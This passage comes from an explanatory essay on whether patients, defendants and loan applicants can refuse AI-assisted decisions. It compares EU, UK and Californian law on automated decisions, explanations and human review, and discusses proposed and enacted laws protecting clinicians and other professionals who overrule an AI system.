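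A second AI opinion also doesn't help Samuel, because it would mean two machines judging his body instead of one. Ploug and Holm's argument is about protection from harm, which isn't the main concern of someone who refuses AI for religious or political reasons. Neither of them seems to have abandoned the right to refuse AI. Holm (2024) listed a right to "human only" care alongside the right to a second opinion. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* summarises a 2025 commentary in which Ploug, Holm and three others call for a right to refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without the patient's consent.

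### Refusal without an alternative

If Nadia's hospital has no radiologist who reads scans unaided, she can refuse the AI only by going without a diagnosis. Yu (2026) argues in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* that a right to refuse is meaningful only when there is a clinically reasonable alternative. Nadia's refusal would still take effect, unlike that of Tess, whose surgeon would have operated regardless.

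Temsah and colleagues argue that patients should have more than a symbolic chance to object to AI, but not an absolute right to forbid every form of AI assistance. A doctor should find out what the patient objects to, tell her where AI materially contributes to her care, work out which uses the hospital can safely avoid, and explain the alternatives. Hospitals needn't maintain a complete parallel service without AI, because that would require extra staff and equipment.

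These two positions are compatible only because a reasonable alternative can be much less than a parallel service. The hospital might have one radiologist who reads scans unaided on Thursdays, or an agreement with another hospital twenty miles away. Nadia would wait longer or travel further. If the hospital offered no alternative and cited its budget, her right would be the symbolic one that Temsah and colleagues reject.

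Temsah and colleagues say that refusal should not lead to coercion or disadvantage, but they also expect it to slow review in some cases. To hold both views, they need to distinguish a disadvantage that follows from doing without the tool from one that the hospital adds. An unaided reading takes longer, so Nadia can't complain about the extra ten minutes, but she could if the hospital moved everyone who refused AI to the back of the queue or recorded her as a difficult patient.

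An alternative can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. If nearly every patient accepts AI, radiologists will get little practice at reading scans without it, and the unaided readings available to the few patients who refuse may become too poor to be worth having.

Yu adds that some patients can't use a right of refusal even when the alternative is good. Discussing AI with a patient in a life-threatening emergency could delay her treatment, and an unconscious patient can't discuss it. Families may also disagree, for example when a teenager accepts AI but her parents don't. Since parents decide for the child's sake, their dislike of technology companies shouldn't be enough to rule out AI if a reading done without it is clearly worse.

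### What patients and clinicians say

Patients in the few small studies available want to be able to opt out of AI in their care. Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, held 15 focus groups with 87 American patients between November 2019 and February 2020. Participants were generally enthusiastic about medical AI but thought that patients with strong feelings should be able to opt out. They also wanted to be able to dispute a system's recommendations and correct its mistakes. Some feared that insurers would pay only for treatment the AI supported, which would make a refusal expensive regardless of hospital policy.

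Those discussions took place before chatbots became common, 93% of the participants were white, and none reported experience of AI in their own care. They also expected their doctors to protect them from the AI's errors. Some may therefore have wanted an opt-out in case a system was bad, and would care less about it if they trusted the safeguards.

Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, surveyed 42 people in 2024, mostly patients and health professionals. Many wanted patients to be able to reject AI, but respondents also raised Yu's concern that this right is meaningless unless an alternative is equally available. One respondent said that hospitals were already using AI widely and that most patients wouldn't know. Patients can't refuse a system they don't know about, so a right of refusal requires hospitals to tell them about it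 first. The survey was a pilot with volunteers, and Smith and Ives don't claim that it represents patients in general.

Neither study shows how many people would refuse AI if refusing meant a six-week wait. That number matters for planning, because a hospital can accommodate two refusals a week far more easily than two hundred. It matters less for whether people have a right to refuse, since few patients refuse blood transfusions and doctors still respect their refusals.

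### Is anyone owed a human judge?

Nadia can leave the hospital, but a defendant can't decline to be sentenced, and Owen, whose benefits claim an AI system assessed, can't pay his rent without a decision. In courts and welfare offices, refusing AI therefore nearly always means demanding that a person decide instead. European data-protection law gives people a qualified right against some fully automated decisions, but that doesn't settle whether they are morally owed a human decision.

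In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) argues that people may refuse AI in at least some high-stakes decisions about them, even if the AI would reach the same conclusion as a human expert. She relies on "recognition respect", the respect people deserve simply as moral agents. In her view, a judge who sends someone to prison for life should understand what this means for that person, personally endorse the judgment and answer for it. An official who merely passes on an AI's output does none of this.

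Susienka also appeals to shared vulnerability. A judge has a body, can suffer, and knows what it is like to depend on other people's decisions. The argument can be extended: the judge could one day be a defendant herself, so she has to be willing to live under the rule she applies, while a machine faces no such risk. Human judges who have to impose harsh sentences may also start to ask whether the law should require those sentences, and Susienka thinks a society loses something if nobody has to face that question.

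She doubts that letting officials overrule the AI would be enough, because psychological and institutional pressure would discourage them from doing so. She cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that officials could become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for systems they only partly control. On this view, Owen needs an official to make the decision rather than simply approve the AI's decision.

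Solove and Matsumi (2024) dispute the argument that machines should decide because people decide badly. Automated decisions tend to rely on what can be counted and leave out the rest, which changes what is being decided. An officer might ask whether Owen can work, whereas a system might in effect measure how closely his records resemble those of people who stopped working.

Susienka goes too far when she says that probabilities give no information about an individual case. Leon's 40% chance of a serious fall is a good reason for him to be careful, and experienced judges also generalise from earlier defendants. A more serious problem is that human decision-makers often don't give people the attention she describes. The bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied, for example, had usually decided before the hearing began. Adding a human to such a process wouldn't guarantee recognition. Susienka's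 argument supports a right to an attentive human, which would cost far more to provide than a right to just any human.

### Huq's alternative

The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines four possible justifications for such a right:

- human decisions might be more accurate across the population;
- individuals have an interest in taking part and giving reasons;
- machine decisions might be insufficiently reasoned or tailored to the individual;
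- relying on machines might harm society more widely.

Huq finds that none of them supports a general right. Accuracy is the easiest to dismiss, because it favours whichever decides better, the human or the AI. His example is Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective system for finding defective water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer. The interest in taking part doesn't clearly require a human decision either, since Owen could submit evidence to a system, and many officials decide from files without meeting anyone.

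Huq also thinks human and machine decisions differ less than they seem to. People decide what a system should predict and what data it should use, so the dispute is about when they take part. Susienka wants someone to take responsibility after Owen's case has arisen, which developers can't do through choices they made years earlier.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", rather than a human one, which would incorporate due process, privacy and equality. It would apply to decisions that officials make in large numbers and for which there is enough past data, such as those on welfare, hiring, bail and sentencing. He would not use machines where nothing measurable reflects what matters, or where the decision requires a moral judgement. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines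 make them.

Individual appeals to a human can make a system less accurate and less fair. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines that mostly wealthy parents appeal against their children's low grades, although the grades are correct. If human reviewers give in, the system makes more errors than before, and the extra errors favour the rich. He therefore wants reviewers to examine the whole system's performance as well as individual complaints.

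This is a persuasive argument for testing systems, but calibration alone would do little for Owen. In the usual statistical sense, a system is well calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the people it gives a 60% chance of qualifying do qualify. If 60% of all claimants qualify, a system could score every one of them at 60% and be perfectly calibrated, but the officer would learn nothing about Owen from his score. Huq's right requires more than calibration, but even an excellent system can be badly wrong about one person. Huq recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was found only when one conscientious person looked into it. However accurate the check was on average, Taylor needed someone with the power to correct her record.

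Huq and Susienka disagree less than their conclusions suggest, although she cites him as an advocate of the right and he actually rejects it. He excludes moral judgements from the decisions machines should make. She limits her claim to high-stakes decisions, and thinks the public should debate their scope. Sentencing divides them because it combines a prediction about whether someone will reoffend with a moral judgement about how long a prison sentence that risk justifies, though both accounts leave the moral judgement to a person.

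Letting each person choose between a human and a machine would work worse in court than in a hospital. Nadia and her radiologist both want the right diagnosis, so she has little to gain by picking whichever reader is easier to fool. A defendant wants to go free, and his lawyer will soon learn whether the judge or the algorithm releases more people like him. If guilty and dangerous defendants can choose the more lenient of the two, the public is less safe. Courts and welfare offices therefore have reason to set one rule for everyone on whether a human or a machine decides, and then let people appeal the result to someone who can change it.

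A job applicant has a weaker claim to a human decision than a defendant has. Susienka's argument depends on duties people already have to each other, such as a judge's to a defendant, and an employer owes less to an applicant it doesn't know. A manager who spends twenty seconds on each of a thousand applications gives the applicants little recognition either. Applicants can still object to a system that selects people by something unrelated to the work. Huq would abandon machine evaluation where no good measure of job performance exists, and a rejected applicant would gain more from that rule than from knowing that a person had glanced at her application.

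## What does the law give people affected by an AI-assisted decision?

Few laws let people refuse AI outright. Most entitle them to an explanation or a human review of the decision. Many apply only when an AI system made the decision with little or no human involvement, so people's rights often depend on how much work the human decision-maker did.

Suppose Marta asks a lender for a loan to buy a van for her flower business. The lender's AI system scores her at 41 out of 100, below the cut-off of 50, and recommends refusal. An employee, Paul, can overrule the system, but he spends about a minute on each case and follows 98 of every 100 recommendations to refuse. He turns Marta down.

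### Europe's rule against fully automated decisions

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

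A company or public body may still automate such a decision if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Someone affected by a decision made under the contract or consent exception can have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. National data-protection authorities enforce Article 22 and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People can also go to court themselves.

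Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 forbids these decisions or only lets people object to them. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) noted that the choice had far-reaching consequences. If people had to object, a lender could automate every refusal and deal only with the few applicants who complained. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved, that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies without anyone having to invoke it. Otherwise, as the lawyer Thomas Helbing points out in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, companies could count on people not knowing their rights. In Hohfeld's terms, the lender owes Marta a duty whether or not she does anything.

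Whether Marta can refuse the AI depends on which exception the lender uses. If the lender relies on her consent, she can withhold it. If it relies on a contract or a statute, she can't stop the system from deciding and can only ask for a person to step in afterwards. European regulators have limited the contract exception. In guidelines revised in 2018, they took the view that automation isn't "necessary" if the company has an effective and less intrusive way to decide.

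Article 22 doesn't help Nadia, who wanted no AI system to read her scan. Her surgeon considers the system's finding along with everything else and then decides, so the decision isn't solely automated.

### When a score counts as the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving a negative assessment of her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

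If the judges had accepted that argument, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA would not have counted as having decided anything, and the lender couldn't have explained the score because lenders generally don't know how an agency arrives at its scores.

The Court of Justice of the EU avoided this result by interpreting "decision" broadly enough to include the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the consumer's score is too low. Since the lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and SCHUFA needs one of the exceptions to do it lawfully. The German judges seriously doubted that it had one, because the German statute regulated how businesses use scores but not how agencies produce them.

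The judgment doesn't define "strongly". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A bank that refuses almost all applicants with low scores clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 70% of them would.

The test also concerns how much the score determines the outcome, not why people follow it. A bank whose staff had checked SCHUFA's record as carefully as Kavita checked her hospital's system would still be drawing strongly on its scores. This seems right from the applicant's point of view, because the score settles her application whether or not the staff checked that record, and only the people who produced the score can explain it.

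Marta's case is different because the lender runs the system itself, so it can't blame an outside agency. Her lawyer would have to argue that Paul's part in the decision was too small to count. The regulators' guidelines require more than token oversight, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Paul has the authority, but a minute is hardly enough to read a set of business accounts. His following 98% of recommendations helps Marta's case but doesn't prove it, since a careful reviewer would also agree with a very accurate system most of the time. It would be more useful to know what Paul looks at and why he disagreed in the other two cases.

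### The right to an explanation

In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

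An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce that ruling, and CK sued again. The judges in the new case appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose the data it used, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the disclosures.

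The Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation, but it didn't adopt the expert's list. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough on its own. The judges reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. They suggested that telling CK how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough.

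For Marta, such an explanation might be "Your business is eleven months old. With two years of accounts, you would have scored 56." This would be useful if she had taken over the shop from an aunt who had run it for twenty years, because she could send the lender her aunt's accounts. But many changes could have raised her score above 50, and the lender chooses which one to mention. Marta also couldn't tell from the explanation whether the age of a business predicts repayment well enough to justify the weight the system gives it, just as Ruth couldn't see how much her adviser's recommendation depended on the weight it gave to safety.

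An explanation can also be false, and CK had good reason to suspect that hers was. The judges required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the score it had sent her and the one behind the refusal of her phone contract. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges found an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake incompatible with the GDPR. These rights are strong in law but can take years to enforce. CK obtained this ruling more than five years after she had first won in court.

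The judgment concerned decisions covered by Article 22. So if Paul had studied Marta's accounts for an hour before refusing her, she couldn't rely on the judgment to get an explanation of how the score affected his decision.

### Explanations of joint decisions

The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. *Article 86*, in the AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text, gives a right to an explanation to anyone affected by a decision that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person made the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

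The right covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, apart from those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes systems used to assess creditworthiness, select job applicants and determine eligibility for public benefits, so both Marta and Owen could use the right. Diane probably couldn't, because AI for reading scans normally counts as high-risk on the grounds that it is a medical device, and Article 86 doesn't cover systems classified that way. Other EU or national laws can also create exceptions. Complaints about breaches go to national market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI systems under the Act.

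Article 86 does not give Marta a right to refuse the AI system or to have someone reconsider her application. The consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under the article must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But Marta would have to bring her challenge by another route, such as discrimination law or the lender's complaints procedure.

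The research programme AlgoSoc published an opinion arguing that Article 86 may have little practical effect because the GDPR already gives people an equivalent right. This is true of fully automated decisions, since Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the right. The argument is less convincing for joint decisions, where Article 86 would require the lender to tell Marta what the system contributed even if Paul had done his job properly.

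It is unclear when people can start to use this right. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) advised consumers that Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the EU adopted the AI omnibus, a law that delayed much of the Act. According to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the lender's, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

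Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main rules for high-risk systems, so it may formally apply already. But Marta would find it hard to use before December 2027, because it depends on a classification that belongs to the delayed rules. The Act also requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation, reports that the deal behind the omnibus set a new fixed date for that duty too. Until that duty applies, Marta may not know there is an AI system to ask about.

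### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate law, the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

The grounds for automating a decision would stay the same, but the Commission also wanted to let companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the decision. Marta's lender could then dismiss Paul and rely on the contract exception, even though employing him shows that it can manage without full automation. Marta would keep the right to human intervention after the decision, but the lender would seldom need her consent, so she would have fewer chances to refuse.

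Governments seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. An early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop those changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's summary of that position, in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), lists changes on sensitive data, scientific research and data breaches, among others, but none on automated decisions. This suggests the Council wants to keep the present rule, though the summary is too short to prove it.

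In late November 2026, negotiations still could not begin because the European Parliament had not adopted its own position. The existing Article 22 and the Court's interpretation of it remain in force.

### Britain's change from prohibition to safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR's Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since changed it more than the Commission proposed to. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article in the UK's version of the regulation with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026.

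Suppose Marta's shop is in Leeds. Under the old rule, her lender needed one of the exceptions before it could refuse her automatically. Now it needs no exception if it doesn't use sensitive data and has an ordinary legal basis for handling her information. It must tell her about the decision and let her make representations, have a person intervene, and contest the result. The prohibition now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, which still require either explicit consent or both a basis in contract or law and a substantial public interest.

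Britain's new articles forbid fewer solely automated decisions, but they also count more decisions as solely automated, because they define these as decisions with no "meaningful human involvement". *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, older guidance from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, counted a decision as solely automated only if no human was involved at all. On a literal reading, a lender could have escaped the old rule by having Paul click a button. The reform makes that harder, and anyone judging whether Paul's involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

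The regulator can investigate and fine lenders that don't provide the safeguards, and people can sue. But the British rules no longer help Marta if she wants a person to consider her application before any machine does, because she can object only after the system has refused her.

### California's opt-out

California comes closest to giving people a right to refuse. In 2025, its privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Businesses that already use this technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules protect California residents, including employees and job applicants, in decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care. They apply only to for-profit businesses above a certain size, so they would not have helped Owen, whose claim went to a public benefits office.

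The rules apply if a business uses a system's output to make a decision without human involvement. For Paul's involvement to count, he must:

- know how to interpret and use the system's output;
- review and analyse that output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of his analysis.

If Marta's shop were in Fresno, she would probably have rights under these rules. Paul may understand the score, and he has the authority to reject it, but he doesn't analyse her accounts. If he met all three conditions, the rules wouldn't apply, and she couldn't use them to opt out or appeal.

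This test is more precise than the European one, and a lender can meet it by giving staff training, time and authority. But it doesn't require Paul ever to disagree with the system. The experiments with wrong advice suggest that a lender could meet all three parts of the test while its staff used hardly any independent judgement in Marta's case.

When the rules apply, the lender must notify Marta before using the system and explain how it decides about people who opt out. She can then opt out. If she lets the system decide, she can ask how it used her data and what part its output played in the result. The lender may withhold trade secrets.

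But the lender doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must understand the system's output, consider what Marta submits, and have the authority to overturn the decision. The lender, not Marta, chooses whether to offer the opt-out or the appeal. Most large lenders will probably prefer appeals, because anyone could opt out, whereas only rejected applicants have a reason to appeal and many won't bother.

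Job applicants can have even fewer rights. An employer needn't offer them an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the system only to assess how well people would do the job, and the system does that effectively without unlawful discrimination. A similar exception covers the allocation of work and pay. The hiring exception resembles Huq's view that people are owed a good decision more than a human one.

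Marta also benefits because the van is for her business. If she had wanted a car for her family, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, would have covered her application, and California's privacy act exempts data covered by that law. The California act also exempts much of the use of credit reports. Many ordinary borrowers will therefore get nothing from the new rules, even though the rules list lending as a significant decision. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act still gives these borrowers the right to learn the main reasons for a refusal.

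The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the rules. Marta can complain to them, but she can't sue the lender for breaking the rules on automated decisions. In Frankfurt, she could take the lender to court herself.

California has since passed a separate law on discipline and dismissal at work, SB 947, which was signed on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Colorado also has a statute, SB 26-189, but an order limits its enforcement.

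### Refusal before or review after

The table shows what Marta could demand under each set of rules. The last column assumes that Paul had considered her application properly and used the score only as advice.

| Law | Refuse the AI beforehand | Human review afterwards | If Paul had really decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the lender needs her consent | Yes, if an exception allows the automated decision | Doesn't apply |
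| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | Explanation of the AI's role |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | No, unless the lender uses sensitive data and needs her consent | Yes | Don't apply |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Yes, unless the lender offers an appeal | Only if the lender chooses to offer an appeal | Don't apply |

None of these laws lets Marta stop a conscientious employee from consulting an AI system. At most, they let her refuse a decision made by a machine, which is much less than Nadia wanted.

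A later review is also a poor substitute for refusal if the reviewer starts from the system's answer. A reviewer who opens Marta's file and sees "41, refuse" may look for reasons to agree. None of these laws expressly requires the reviewer to read her accounts before seeing the score.

Even so, Marta may prefer the review. If she opts out, she gives up the chance of immediate approval by the system, and the person who decides instead may be slower, stricter or prejudiced against people like her. With a review, she can accept a favourable conclusion and challenge an unfavourable one. A review can also use evidence the system never had, such as the aunt's accounts. It would do much less for an applicant who has nothing to add and simply objects to being judged by a machine.

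## Does the law protect professionals who overrule an AI?

Suppose Paul, the lender's employee, starts reading applications properly and overrules ten of every hundred refusals instead of two. His manager complains that he is slowing the team down and gives him a poor appraisal. Marta's chance of a fair hearing depends on employees like Paul being willing to disagree with the system, so it matters to her whether the lender is allowed to punish him for it.

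Lawmakers have often required that professionals be able to overrule an AI. They have been slower to stop employers from penalising professionals who do, and even the most protective bill would leave these professionals open to lawsuits.

### Europe's duty to make overruling possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems, such as the one that scored Marta. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

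- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it safely, for instance with a stop button.

The duty to make this possible falls mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider builds some safeguards into the system and identifies others for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place. Article 26(2) also requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

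These rules exist to protect people like Marta, and Paul is effectively one of the system's safety measures. His decision to reverse a refusal has to take effect, so he must have what Hohfeld calls a power. But Article 14 gives him no claim against the lender. It doesn't forbid the lender from marking him down for overruling the system, and it offers him no remedy if the lender does.

Paul could argue that an employee who loses his bonus for overruling the system lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. Once the delayed rules for high-risk systems apply, he could take that argument to the market surveillance authority. Even if the authority made the lender change its practice, he would still need employment law to get his bonus back.

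Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An overseer with doubts only has to withhold confirmation, whereas Paul has to overrule the system's recommendation, which makes him much easier to single out.

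### The Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Edward Markey introduced on 9 October 2025, would give American health professionals the personal claim that Paul lacks. In a press release, *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025), his office said, without giving figures, that health workers often can't override AI decisions or face sanctions for doing so. At the end of August 2026, LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) still listed the bill in the committee that received it on the day it was introduced.

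If the bill became law, Diane's hospital would need a policy ensuring that the AI's output never replaced a professional's independent judgement. It would also have to let her surgeon override the system "in a timely manner" whenever the surgeon judged this appropriate for the patient, or necessary to comply with the law. A hospital that made surgeons fill in a twelve-field form and telephone the department head would probably fail to meet this requirement in an emergency.

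The hospital would also have to train staff in how to use and override the system, how its developers built it, and where it might be biased. A committee would meet at least every three months to review how the policy was working. It would have at least as many non-managers as managers and would include any union that represents the staff.

If the surgeon overrode the system in line with these rules, the hospital could not take any "adverse employment action" against her for doing so. The bill defines this term broadly to include dismissal, a worse work schedule, a missed promotion, a poor performance review and the loss of admitting privileges. The bill also protects doctors who admit patients to a hospital but are not its employees.

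A surgeon who suffered retaliation could sue in federal court. The court could award up to three times her losses, plus $5,000 to $20,000 for each violation. It could also reinstate her temporarily, which would protect her almost as well as an immunity because she could keep working while she contested her dismissal.

Her right to sue covers only retaliation. If the hospital never trained her, or gave her no practical way to override the system, she would have to complain to the Department of Health and Human Services, which could fine the hospital. A state attorney general could also bring a case.

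The most unusual part of the bill concerns "override data", meaning any record of whether staff followed or overrode the AI. The hospital's policy would have to prohibit sharing such data about a named professional, or about a group so small that its members could be identified. There are two exceptions. The hospital could tell a patient about a decision in her own care, and release the data in legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or any other breach of the law.

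The bill doesn't define "sharing". It would clearly stop the hospital from sending the vendor a list of surgeons ranked by how often they overrode the system. It is less clear whether the hospital's own IT staff could send that list to the department head. If they could, the head would know which surgeons to watch, although punishing a surgeon for her place on the list would be illegal.

### What American states have enacted

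Several states have passed laws on professional judgement in a narrower setting, where an insurer decides whether care is medically necessary. Suppose Diane's surgeon recommends the operation, but her insurer's AI system concludes that she doesn't need it. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) describes four laws from 2025 that would affect what happens next.

| State | Rule for the insurer |
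|---|---|
| Nebraska | An AI algorithm can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Arizona | The medical director must review each denial individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| Maryland | The software must use the patient's own history rather than group data, and must not replace the judgement of health care providers |
| Texas | An automated system may not make a denial, even partly |

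Nebraska's rule is the easiest to satisfy with a token review, because an insurer might argue that a doctor's brief agreement gave the denial a second basis. That argument is harder to make under the Texas rule. Most of these rules apply only to refusals and delays, so an insurer could still let the system approve care on its own. This limit makes sense if a wrongful refusal harms patients more than a needless approval does.

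These laws protect Diane, and they give the insurer's medical director a job that software can't take over. But as the American Medical Association describes them, they don't stop the insurer from cutting the director's bonus for approving too many operations. The Right to Override Act would, because it counts people who make coverage decisions for health plans as health professionals.

California came closer to protecting clinicians directly. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which takes effect in January 2027. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1979*, hospitals and clinics must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that clinicians can still exercise independent professional judgement when an AI system informs a patient's care. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains that a violation counts as unprofessional conduct, which the Medical Board of California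 and other professional boards can punish.

Hospitals had opposed an earlier version of AB 1979. The California Hospital Association complained that it would make a hospital legally responsible for something "only the individual practitioner can actually do or fail to do". This is a reasonable objection to a duty to make doctors think for themselves, but a much weaker one to the final wording, which requires the hospital to preserve their ability to do so. The association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) lists its position on the amended bill as neutral. How far the duty extends is still unclear. Joan, who can no longer read a scan without the system's marks on it, has permission to disagree but arguably not the ability, and a court might have to decide whether reasonable steps include retraining her.

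### The bill California vetoed

On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they campaigned for, but lost two that would have protected health workers.

The bill's final text (GovBuddy, *AB 2575*, 2026) would have barred employers from retaliating against someone caring for patients "based solely on" their overriding or relying on an AI system. Employees would still have had to meet the normal standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except any that required them to defer to the AI. They could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner.

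According to Holland & Knight, Newsom thought the "solely" test impractical and said that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. The bill already addressed the second objection, since it did not require the Commissioner to decide whether the employee had met those standards. But if a hospital said it had dismissed a surgeon for missing three cancers, and she called this an excuse, it would be hard to tell who was right without forming some view of the scans. The Commissioner could have taken advice from an independent doctor, so the lack of expertise was a better reason to improve the procedure than to abandon the protection.

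The word "solely" would also have weakened the bill for employees. A hospital can nearly always find a second complaint, such as late paperwork, and say the override wasn't its only reason. The Right to Override Act avoids this by forbidding adverse action "because" a professional overrode the system.

The bill had already lost another protection before it reached Newsom. The California Assembly Committee on Health's analysis of *AB 2575* (2026) describes a March version that would have required hospitals to tell clinicians what data the system used, how it had performed and what its known limitations were, with enough time to consider the information. Diane's surgeon would then have known whether the system had used the scan from ten years ago. The final text still protected the surgeon's decision to disagree, but it no longer required hospitals to give her the information that might justify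 it.

California's SB 947 offers some indirect protection, because it will prevent employers from disciplining or firing anyone based on software output alone. If a hospital's software scored surgeons by how often they followed the AI, the hospital could not fire the surgeon with the lowest score without corroborating evidence. But Holland & Knight lists supervisors' reviews as one kind of corroboration, and a supervisor who dislikes overrides may already have given that surgeon a bad review.

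### Lawsuits over following and overruling

The Right to Override Act would protect a surgeon from her employer, but it states that it would not shield anyone from a patient's malpractice or negligence claim over care provided by overriding an AI.

In general, a patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and that this caused harm. A doctor therefore isn't negligent merely because she overruled an AI that was right or followed one that was wrong. But either choice can lead to a lawsuit. If the surgeon dismisses a correct finding of cancer and the tumour spreads, Diane's lawyer can show the jury a written warning that the surgeon ignored. If the surgeon follows a wrong finding and removes part of a healthy lung, the lawyer can ask why she didn't look at the old scan.

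Patients rarely sue over decisions that turned out well. The surgeon who overruled 13 findings and was right about 8 of them improved the accuracy of her hospital's decisions, but she could face lawsuits over the other five and would get no credit for the eight mistakes she prevented. Following the system may feel safer, as it perhaps did for the bail judges, because she can at least say she did what an accurate tool recommended.

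Diane might also sue the hospital that chose the system and the vendor that made it. Both could argue that the surgeon should have caught the system's error, and that the surgeon's failure to overrule it was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the legal link between their own mistakes and the harm. If that defence succeeded, they would owe Diane nothing for those mistakes.

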